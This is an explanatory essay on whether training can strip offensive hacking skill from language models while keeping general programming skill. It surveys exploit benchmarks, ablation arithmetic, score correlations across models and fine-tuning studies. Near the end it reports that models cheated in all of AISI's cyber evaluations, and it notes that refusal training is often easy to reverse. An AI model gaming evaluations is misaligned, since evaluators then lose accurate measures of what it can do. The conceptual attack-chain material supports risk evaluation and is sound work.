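# Can offensive cyber skill be separated from general problem-solving skill in training?

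## What offensive cyber skill is and what separating it would mean

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find weaknesses in software or networks and use them to gain unauthorised control or access. Professional security testers, criminals and intelligence services have this skill, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have acquired a good deal of it. Developers mostly sell these models for their general problem-solving skill, which is the ability to program, debug, reason and carry out long tasks across many subjects. Separating the two skills would mean training a model that has the general skill but not the offensive one. A developer could offer such a model to anyone without monitoring users for hacking. People who build and test models disagree about whether training can produce one.

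Most working programmers have never broken into a computer system and would not know how to start, so people can have general programming skill without offensive cyber skill. This may not show that the two can be separated in a model, since perhaps programmers lack only a few years of practice, and a model can get through a lot of practice quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, sees attack skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

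### The stages of training

A developer trains a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and program code, and it learns most of its facts at this stage. Mid-training continues on a smaller set of selected, high-quality data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples of the answers the developer wants. Reinforcement learning (RL) then gives the model tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. An RL environment consists of a task, its tools and its automatic scoring rule. For a coding model, a typical environment might be a broken program and a set of checks that the repaired version must pass. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that the developer either keeps on its own servers or publishes.

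Developers can intervene at every stage. They can remove writing about hacking from the pretraining text (data filtering), leave hacking exercises out of the later stages, choose RL environments that reward other things, or alter the finished weights so that the model loses a chosen skill (unlearning).

### What an attack consists of

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an association of large AI developers, advises companies to write out that chain and look for the steps where a model's help would matter most. A full chain includes steps such as tricking employees and staying hidden afterwards, but most tests of models focus on finding a vulnerability, developing an exploit and moving through a network.

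A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone do what they have no permission to do. Finding one means reading a lot of unfamiliar code, tracing how outside data reaches a particular line, and noticing an assumption that the data could violate. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test built on real flaws, describes searches across thousands of files and millions of lines. None of these abilities is specific to hacking, since good programmers also use them to debug.

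An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain control or access. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into successive stages. The attacker gets the faulty code to run, makes the program misbehave, and turns the misbehaviour into primitives, which are small, dependable powers over the target, such as reading a chosen piece of its memory. The attacker then extends those powers beyond any enclosure the program's makers built around the risky part, and finally takes over what the program executes. This requires general abilities such as exact reasoning about what a program does while it runs, adaptation when an attempt fails, and persistence. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same list. But the attacker also needs more specialised knowledge of how computers lay out memory and of the defences that engineers have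 added over the decades, and an ordinary web developer might never work with either.

An attacker who has gained access to one machine then moves through the network to reach others. Many of the steps resemble system administration, such as reading configuration files, noticing a reused password and working out which account can reach which server. The hard part is carrying out dozens of them in sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists ways models fail at long simulated operations, including losing track of the context, taking the wrong branch, planning into a dead end and troubleshooting badly. Any of these failures would also ruin non-cyber work such as a database migration.

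### One missing check, three people

Suppose a program reads a customer's name from a file. The programmer set aside room for 64 characters but forgot to check the length, so a longer name overwrites neighbouring memory that the program uses for something else.

The programmer fixing this starts from a bug report. She reads the code, follows the name from the file to the place where the program copies it, finds the forgotten assumption and adds the check. If she is careful, she also writes a test that uses a file with a very long name, which should break the old version but not the new one.

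The tester has no bug report. He looks at the file format, wonders what happens if the name is too long, and makes a file that crashes the program. He may use automated tools such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, and sanitizers. Sanitizers are checks added when the program is compiled, and they stop it with an error report as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. He ends up with roughly the same file as the programmer.

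The attacker also starts with that file, but a crash is of little use to her because she needs the program to keep running and do what she wants. To do this, she must make the spilled characters change the neighbouring memory in a way she has chosen. Unlike the programmer and the tester, she therefore has to find out what sits next to the name, control what lands there, and get past defences that make this unpredictable, such as the random placement of a program's parts in memory.

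All three trace the input, identify the false assumption, and can finish with a file that triggers the flaw. The attacker's work differs from the others' only after the crash. CyberGym shows this overlap unusually clearly. A model passes one of its tasks by producing an input that crashes the program before the fix but not after it, which is almost exactly the careful programmer's test. Training a model to repair bugs and write tests for the repairs therefore looks like practice for CyberGym, whether or not anyone had security in mind.

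Lee and Brumley think that a model that can crash a process is fundamentally different, from a security point of view, from one that can take control of it. In their experiments, publicly available models routinely crashed a hardened browser engine but almost never took control of it. This could mean that exploitation is a distinct skill that a developer might leave out, or that it is the harder part of a single skill. Lee and Brumley's emphasis on the underlying reasoning ability of the unreleased model that did succeed, on 18 of 41 flaws, fits the second interpretation.

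### The overlap of offence and defence

The length check also shows why specialists call this kind of skill dual-use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that identifying a vulnerability enables an attacker to exploit it and a defender to patch it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 real vulnerabilities to test the defender's whole job, which is to discover the flaw, demonstrate it with an input and write the patch. An attacker also needs to do the first two.

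The overlap with defensive work continues past the crash. According to the ExploitGym paper, defenders write exploits to judge how severe a flaw is, decide which patches come first, and check that a defence holds. Something similar is true of networks. AISI describes a project in which a model found five steps that, chained together, let an ordinary user of a misconfigured system reach other people's data. Finding this route cost under £150, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. AISI says the work resembles what its simulated network attacks assess.

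*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gradient by extending one request in steps. A user first asks a model to scan some private code for syntax errors, which is harmless. Scanning it for common security flaws instead would help an attacker a little and a defender a lot. If the user also asks for an exploit for any flaws found, the model would be doing the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to find targets and run the exploit against them, it would be doing nearly the whole attack. A developer has to draw a line somewhere among these steps. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic chose to permit the search for vulnerabilities in source code and to block it in compiled programs, where attackers do more of their searching. That rule restricts what users may ask for. For separating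 skills in training, the later steps seem a more promising target, because a model that could not find flaws in source code would presumably be a poor debugger.

### Knowledge, skill and willingness

A model can fail to hack something for different reasons. It may lack knowledge, such as what an overflow is or which defences a given browser uses. It may have that knowledge but lack skill, the ability to carry the task through. Or it may have both but lack willingness, and so decline.

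Knowledge is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's methods, many evaluations in 2023 still consisted of graded questions and answers, but AISI more or less skipped that phase and went to practical hacking puzzles. The difference matters because knowledge and skill can change independently. A model that has lost a fact may look it up or work it out again from the code in front of it, while one that gets a perfect score on a security quiz may make no progress on a real program.

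Training a model to refuse is different from removing its skill. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, each with a different preamble. All three models refused one and complied with the other, so the difference was not in their ability. Developers assume as much in their own procedures. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards, and it measures cyber skill with the safeguards off. When a model refuses, the skill is still in the weights. This may be tolerable when the model runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can also monitor users and block accounts. Those measures are gone once the weights are public, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that refusal training is often easy to reverse. This is much of the reason for wanting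 to remove the skill itself.

### Three tests of separation

Separation, then, means lowering offensive skill through choices in training while general skill stays nearly unchanged, with a reduction that lasts. That gives three things to check:

- Scores on cyber tests fall.
- Scores on general tests hold.
- The fall survives elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools or further training to find out the most a model can do.

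The best evidence for the fall in cyber scores comes from an ablation, a comparison of two models that a developer trained alike except for one component. Here the component is cyber training, and the natural thing to ask is how much of the improvement over an earlier model turns up anyway when the developer leaves it out:

retained share = (score without cyber training − earlier baseline) / (score with cyber training − earlier baseline)

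In a hypothetical example, last year's model scored 20 on a cyber test. This year's model scores 60 with cyber training, and an otherwise identical model trained without it scores 50. The retained share is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 75%. Other training produced three quarters of the gain, so leaving out the cyber tasks had a fairly small effect. If the model without cyber training had scored 24, the retained share would be 4/40, or 10%, and separation would look promising.

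The twin's score of 24 on the cyber test is only promising, because its general skill may have dropped too. Suppose the cyber-trained model scores 80 on a programming test. If the twin scores 79, general skill has held. If it scores 60, the developer has just built a weaker model. The twin may also have been close to having the cyber skill already, which would be the case if an outsider could raise its cyber score from 24 to 57 with a modest set of hacking exercises. Some recovery alone doesn't show this, since a capable model can learn almost any subject from enough examples. The recovery has to take less effort than teaching the skill to a model that never had it.

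The formula misleads in a few predictable ways. Near the top of a scale, the retained share approaches 100% even if one twin would be far better at harder problems. If the twins score 98 and 97 against a baseline of 20, for example, the share is 77/78. When the two new models have barely improved on the baseline, the denominator is so small that a couple of lucky runs can change the result substantially. The share can also differ by step, high on a test that rewards crashes and low on one that rewards control, so a single figure for "cyber" may hide this difference. The worst problem is that outsiders seldom see a true ablation and have to compare models that also differ in size, data and age, which makes any retained share they calculate a rough estimate.

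A low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of skill. Lee and Brumley ran their models in a plain environment, then with coaching along the way, then inside the software that each model's own maker supplies. One public model managed to run its own code on the target only in its maker's software. Anthropic has a variant of the same test in which a model that stops early gets a message to keep trying. For Claude Opus 5, this raised the average from 9.62 of the test's 16 milestones to 10.14. A gain of that size suggests that encouragement alone doesn't uncover much, and further training is the more serious challenge. AISI says that it did no special elicitation on the openly published models it tested and so probably underestimates them slightly. Published cyber scores are best read as minimum estimates of a model's skill.

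### What the main tests measure

The tests differ in what they hand the model at the start, and that decides which step of an attack they measure.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (CTF) sets, such as Cybench (40 tasks) and NYU CTF (200) | A hacking-contest puzzle, usually a small program with a planted flaw | Retrieving a hidden string | Wang and colleagues |
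| CyberGym | A real program's code before a fix, and a description of the flaw (1,507 flaws) | An input that crashes the old version and not the fixed one | Wang and colleagues |
| OSS-Fuzz | A way into a real, fully patched program, with no hint of a flaw (about 830 entry points) | Marks from 0.2 for a memory crash to 1.0 for taking over the program's flow | Anthropic |
| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine | An exploit that copies a secret; half marks for partial control | Anthropic |
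| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, each with its patch | Up to 16 milestones in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running one's own | Lee and Brumley |
| ExploitGym | An input that already triggers a known flaw (898 flaws) | Reading a secret that only unauthorised code execution can reach | Wang and colleagues |
| CyScenarioBench | A simulated organisation with monitoring and staff | Completing a multi-stage operation | Anthropic |
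| AISI's cyber ranges | A foothold in a simulated company or industrial network | Reaching a set end state, with a count of the steps completed | AISI |

CTF sets are the oldest of these and the furthest from real work, because designers build each puzzle to have a solution. CyberGym was a response to this. In its standard task, the model has to reproduce a flaw that has already been found, which takes human experts about five hours per flaw. Other settings give the model less or more help, from the code alone to the finished patch. The best systems in the 2025 paper solved about a fifth of the tasks, but by July 2026 Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because top models were scoring at or near the maximum. The ceiling problem would therefore badly distort a retained share calculated on CyberGym today.

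Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, which takes its name and programs from a Google bug-hunting service, is useful here because it scores finding and exploiting flaws on one scale. A model with many low scores and few high ones can find flaws but can do little with them. Firefox 147 and ExploitGym supply the crash, so they test only exploitation. Firefox 147 also leaves out some of the browser's outer defences, so success there falls short of a working attack on a user's browser, while ExploitGym lets the tester switch standard defences on and off. ExploitGym also includes a second check that the model used the intended flaw rather than another. Anthropic runs a slightly smaller version with 869 flaws and uses the model being tested for this check, which is not ideal.

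ExploitBench gives the most detail about where a model stops. Its lowest tier mostly tests whether a model can read the patch, and Lee and Brumley count it as a floor. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of eliciting exploitation skill, separately reports the share of runs that reach the top two tiers, because several public models reach the middle tiers and struggle to go further. Scores on those top tiers are probably the most useful for studying separation, since the tasks there are least like what programmers do.

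CyScenarioBench and the ranges test whole attacks. The security firm Irregular built CyScenarioBench, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the aim as carrying out an attack from end to end, including recovering from failures. The scenarios are new and private, so they should not have appeared in any model's training data. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert around 20 hours. "Doing Life" is similar but adds some basic defences, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI also has tasks that each test a single skill, such as reverse engineering. It grades them by the experience a human would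 need, from technical non-experts to specialists with ten or more years' experience.

The ranges come closest to the attacks people fear, but their results are the hardest to interpret. When a model stalls halfway through "The Last Ones", AISI cannot tell from the step count whether the next step was beyond its hacking skill or whether it had lost track of the task, as it might in any task of that length. A developer who reports a lower score on a range therefore has to show that the same model can still handle equally long tasks unrelated to security.

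## How closely cyber scores follow general ability across models

Across existing models, offensive cyber skill and general skill look closer to one skill than to two separate ones, with some large exceptions. If the two were nearly unrelated, some models that program very well would be very bad at hacking, and some mediocre models would be good at it. If they were a single skill, a model's scores in mathematics and programming would be enough to predict its cyber scores.

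### Reducing a table of scores to a few factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts with a table of scores that has one row for each model and one column for each test. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component, then the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on until none remains. When models that do well on one test do well on all of them, the first component explains most of the variation, and a single number can summarize a model's scores. When the tests have nothing in common, each component explains a similar small share.

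The arithmetic is easy in one special case. Suppose there are p tests on a common scale, and every pair of tests has the same correlation r. Then:

share explained by the first component = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

With ten unrelated tests (r = 0), the share is 10%. With r = 0.7, it is 73%.

Psychologists have long done this kind of analysis on people's test results, and they call the dominant factor g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the method to the results of 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 tests. Two papers from 2024 had already made the approach familiar. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto) found that a few components captured most of the differences between roughly a hundred public models. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues) used the first component as a measure of general capability and checked how closely various safety tests followed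 it. Many of the tests followed it so closely that they seemed to measure capability more than safety.

The number of factors a study finds in models' test scores depends partly on which tests it includes. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found a single general factor.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, applies PCA to a larger and more recent table of scores, the data behind an index that combines 39 tests. The first component explains about half the variation. Every large weight in it is positive, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for very hard mathematics, so it looks like general ability. Models score high on the second component if they are good at long practical tasks and bad at vision and mathematics.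 The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". This component is weak statistical evidence because it is barely larger than random data would produce, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on programming agents and suggests that a developer's priorities can make a model's abilities uneven.

None of the heavily weighted tests is a cyber test, and PCA can't find a cyber factor in a table with little or no cyber data. Epoch AI also filled many gaps in the table with estimates from models that had similar scores, which probably makes the models' profiles look slightly more alike than they are.

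Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, with medians of 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so there is no separate figure for cyber. If cyber tests followed the same overall pattern, models' ranks on another test would typically account for only about half the variation in their ranks on a cyber test (0.73 squared is 0.53).

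Even that may overstate the link, because both scores rise with release date. Epoch AI warns that a test with scores from 2019 to 2025 will tend to correlate with any other test covering those years, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at practically everything. Similarly, height correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages because older children are both taller and better readers, but the correlation mostly disappears within a single class. For separation, the relevant measure is how closely the two skills correlate among models released around the same time.

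### Cyber scores rising with everything else

Cyber scores have risen sharply over the same period as other scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that success on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Practice at programming may explain some of this rise, since Codex models are OpenAI's programming models. But the same post says that OpenAI was investing in making its models better at defensive security work, which overlaps with offence, so some of the rise could come from that investment.

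The next big jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's range "The Last Ones". AISI reported that it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level the same month and became the second model to finish the range. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family. The result is also part of the background to AISI's view that attack skill is a by-product of general progress. Because two rival companies made similar gains at the same time, a shared cause seems more likely than something specific to one company's training methods. That cause could be general ability, but both companies could also have added hacking exercises to training, which would have produced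 much the same scores on AISI's tests.

AISI's results of December 2026 look like even stronger evidence that cyber skill and general ability rise together. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the range with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. These skills would be just as useful in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra also improved sharply in other subjects, with a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that take most mathematicians weeks each, according to SiliconANGLE's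 *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The change from failing every time to succeeding every time probably exaggerates the improvement. A range counts as solved only if the model finishes it, so a model that is slightly too weak can fail every time and a somewhat better one can succeed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Irregular's tests are more finely graded, and they show a large but less extreme change. Irregular reports that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group.

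### Models with lopsided scores

The most striking exception so far is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Kimi K3*, the company's own description of the model, puts it level with the leading US models on several programming tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Kimi K3 scored 88.3, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test with more widely spread scores, they scored 67.5, 70.0 and 73.0 respectively.

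AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never took full control of the target on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, against step 28.5 for the leading models. The gap on the range is probably wider than these averages suggest, because the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. Kimi K3 still completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts.

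This model scored about as well as the best models in programming and much worse in hacking, but the two comparisons used different safeguard settings. Moonshot ran its programming tests on Claude Fable 5 with safeguards on, and these diverted some tasks to a fallback (35% of tasks on one long programming test). AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the hacking tests. The programming comparison therefore understates the ability of at least one US model, while the hacking comparison measures the US models' full ability.

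A bigger worry is that well-known programming tests may overstate Kimi K3's programming ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, shows how this can happen. It includes PortBench, a test CAISI wrote and has kept private, in which a model rewrites a program in a different language. The scores below come from an earlier round of testing than the Kimi K3 figures, so the two sets are not comparable.

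| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploits) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 95.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 |

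Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gets 53% of GPT-5.5's score on both exploits and the private programming test, but 93% on the public programming test. Its hacking therefore looks weak relative to its programming only when programming is measured with the public test. This is one model, and ratios between tests on different scales are crude, but a PortBench score for Kimi K3 would be very informative. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, reports exceptionally strong scores for Kimi K3 along with some brittleness. This is roughly what one would expect if Moonshot had tuned the model towards familiar tests.

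The US columns give better evidence of a loose link. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 score about the same on PortBench and, within the margin of error, on hacking puzzles, but they are more than 16 points apart on exploits. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have almost equal exploit scores but are 17 points apart on PortBench and 22 on the puzzles. So even among the top models, exploit scores don't follow programming or hacking puzzle scores very closely.

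In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and fitted a trend line starting in early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The trend tracks cyber scores over time without accounting for general ability, so the 7-month lead alone might only mean that Mythos Preview was an unusually good model overall. The CAISI scores suggest that it also had an advantage specific to exploits.

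Most of the tests in that index measure exploitation. Epoch AI thought the improvement in finding flaws was unclear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May 2026, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to look for them. On curl, which has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models were apparently already very good at finding flaws but rarely able to use them to take over a program. Finding a flaw is much like debugging, so perhaps it follows general ability closely, while exploitation can run ahead or fall behind.

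Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best openly published models 4 months behind the best closed ones in general capability and 6 to 7 months behind in cyber. CAISI found the opposite order for GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model that matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in cyber. AISI estimated a cyber lag of 4 months on short tasks and nearly 7 on its main range. In these comparisons, cyber skill differs from general skill by two or three months of progress, far less than a developer would need to build a model that can't hack. The direction of the difference depends on who picks the tests.

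### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 could have learned programming without exploitation through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic screens requests to its models and blocks advanced offensive ones, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain a lot of programming and very little exploitation.

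If this is right, it suggests that offensive cyber skill can be separated from general problem-solving skill in training. Moonshot would have accidentally produced a model that is strong at programming but weak at exploits, which is roughly what other developers might want to do deliberately.

Moonshot's own footnotes offer some support for this. On the company's in-house programming test, which includes some security tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back on 14 of the 80 tasks, and 10 of the 80 triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard. Someone collecting answers from these models would therefore have been missing some on security.

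But if Chinese developers in general were learning from US models' answers with the hacking removed, GLM-5.2's cyber skill should trail its general skill, and CAISI found it slightly ahead. This is only a partial test, since Z.ai may not have distilled anything. The history of US models is a more serious problem for the theory. Before Mythos Preview, they too could rarely turn a flaw into full control of a program, even though their developers were free to train them on whatever they liked. Kimi K3 also completed 17 steps on the range, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 managed, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Kimi K3's cyber skill is therefore roughly that of a US model from a few months earlier, which needs no special explanation. Its programming scores look newer than that, which does need explaining, but test tuning would account for it about as well as distillation.

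Z.ai's next model also seems to show cyber skill lagging behind general ability rather than being separate from it. GLM-5.2 never achieved full control on ExploitBench. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. However, the two results involve different targets, and Z.ai may have changed its training between the models. Distillation may still partly explain Kimi K3's results, but there is little evidence for it.

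### Why correlation cannot settle the question

Suppose a model's cyber skill comes partly from general training and partly from specific practice at hacking:

cyber skill = a × general training + b × cyber training

Now suppose that developers always increase both together, so that cyber training is a fixed fraction k of general training. Then:

cyber skill = (a + b × k) × general training

A table of finished models' scores can show the sum a + bk, but not how much of it is a. If a is 0.9 and bk is 0.1, general training produces nearly all the hacking skill, so leaving out the cyber tasks removes little of it, and the retained share defined earlier, a / (a + bk), is 90%. If the two values are swapped, leaving out the cyber tasks removes most of the skill, and the retained share is 10%. The scores, correlations and principal components would be identical in both cases.

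Epoch AI makes the same point about skills in general. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines all skills, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Test scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and heavy spending on specialised training data as potentially stronger evidence.

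Model size also makes the correlation between cyber and general scores hard to interpret. Larger models learn more from all their training text, including any about hacking. Both scores would therefore rise with size, even if removing the hacking text would have kept the cyber scores flat.

The tests also introduce errors. In the table above, GLM-5.2 scores higher than Mythos Preview on SMT 2025, but only because both are near the maximum score. When general tests reach that point, models of quite different ability look equal, and any remaining difference in their cyber scores looks like separation between the two skills. If scores reach the maximum on cyber tests first, models can look equally good at cyber when they aren't. This is partly why some people thought GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good at hacking, since scores were already near the maximum on several of the tests first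 used to compare them. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

Kimi K3's developer may have departed from the usual fixed proportion of cyber to general training, but outsiders don't know how much cyber training the model had. Estimating *a* requires holding general training constant and changing only the cyber training.

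## How skill transfers between programming, hacking contests and research tasks

If offensive cyber skill is separate from general skill, training a model on hacking should improve its hacking and little else, and training it on programming should leave its hacking ability roughly unchanged. Researchers can check this by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. These experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time than comparisons of finished models do. Their main weakness is that nearly all use small open models, whose pretraining data probably included a good deal about hacking.

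### Practice at hacking contests

Two papers by researchers at Monash University and Amazon Web Services report the clearest before-and-after scores. Both fine-tune Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on trajectories. A trajectory is a full record of one attempt at a capture-the-flag puzzle, including the model's reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 658 puzzles from past contests in working form, ran two other models on them, and kept 486 successful trajectories. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated trajectories without working puzzles, using 6,188 solutions that contestants had published. One language model played the contestant while a second, which could see the solution, imitated the computer. This produced 9,464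 usable trajectories.

The test puzzles come from three sets, aimed at school pupils (InterCode-CTF), university students (NYU CTF) and professionals (Cybench). The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Training trajectories | School (91) | University (192) | Professional (40) | All (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 41.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| | 486 (CTF-Dojo) | 53.8 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
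| | 9,464 (Cyber-Zero) | 64.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 60.4 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 20.1 |
| | 486 (CTF-Dojo) | 71.4 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| | 9,464 (Cyber-Zero) | 73.6 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| | 486 (CTF-Dojo) | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| | 9,464 (Cyber-Zero) | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |

The largest model solved 71 puzzles before training, 103 after training on the small set and 108 after training on the large one. Since 486 examples can hardly teach a subject as broad as hacking, the model probably already had much of the necessary knowledge and mainly learned how to use it. It also outperformed both models whose attempts it was trained on, DeepSeek-V3 (30.3%) and Qwen3-Coder (24.5%). This is possible because the training set contains only successful attempts, some of which those models made with hints from published solutions.

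The training did more than make the models more consistent. Zhuo and colleagues gave the 14B model up to five attempts at each university puzzle, and the version without hacking practice never caught up with the fine-tuned one. Even the best model solved only 26 of the 192 university puzzles. The size of the smaller training set is more worrying for separating cyber skill from general skill, because a reduction in cyber skill has to survive further training.

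The main results in both papers are broken down by contest rather than by category, so it is hard to tell whether the gains reached kinds of puzzle that the training barely covered. Zhuo and colleagues report that the CTF-Dojo training data came from 274 puzzles, of which 141 were cryptography and only 20 were binary exploitation, where contestants take control of a running program. The 32B model's net gain was 32 puzzles, and 21 of those came on the school and professional sets, which have just two binary exploitation puzzles each. Most of the improvement was therefore outside exploitation, the part of offensive skill that looked most distinct from ordinary programming.

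### What hacking practice does to general skill

Neither paper tests the fine-tuned models on ordinary programming or mathematics. *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Alibaba built XekRung, a security model, from Qwen3-8B with much heavier training than a few thousand trajectories. It trained the model on 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of security text, then on about 300,000 worked examples to imitate, and then with reinforcement learning on about 120,000 tasks, 30% of them general reasoning. The model's average over 15 security tests rose from 72.0 to 81.0, while its average over 35 general tests fell from 73.3 to 72.5.

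A lot of security training barely changed XekRung's average score across 35 tests of general skill, as we would expect if the two kinds of skill were separate, but some individual scores changed a lot. XekRung rose from 62.2 to 70.4 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 71.1 to 73.5 on competition mathematics. It fell from 69.6 to 56.0 on SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension, and from 44.2 to 32.2 at predicting the last word of a passage. Alibaba also mixed general tasks into the training to prevent forgetting, so the results are weak evidence of what security training would do alone. None of the 35 tests measures programming, the general skill that matters most here.

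The security gain is also concentrated in a few tests. About four fifths of it comes from four tests in one set, CTIBench, which covers the analysis of threat reports and published vulnerabilities. The reinforcement learning directly rewarded three of those four tasks. The other eleven tests improved by about 2 points on average. Some of them had little room for improvement, but the score on a Chinese-language certification exam rose only from 55.8 to 57.7. If practice at one security task helps so little with related ones, "cyber skill" may be several separate skills.

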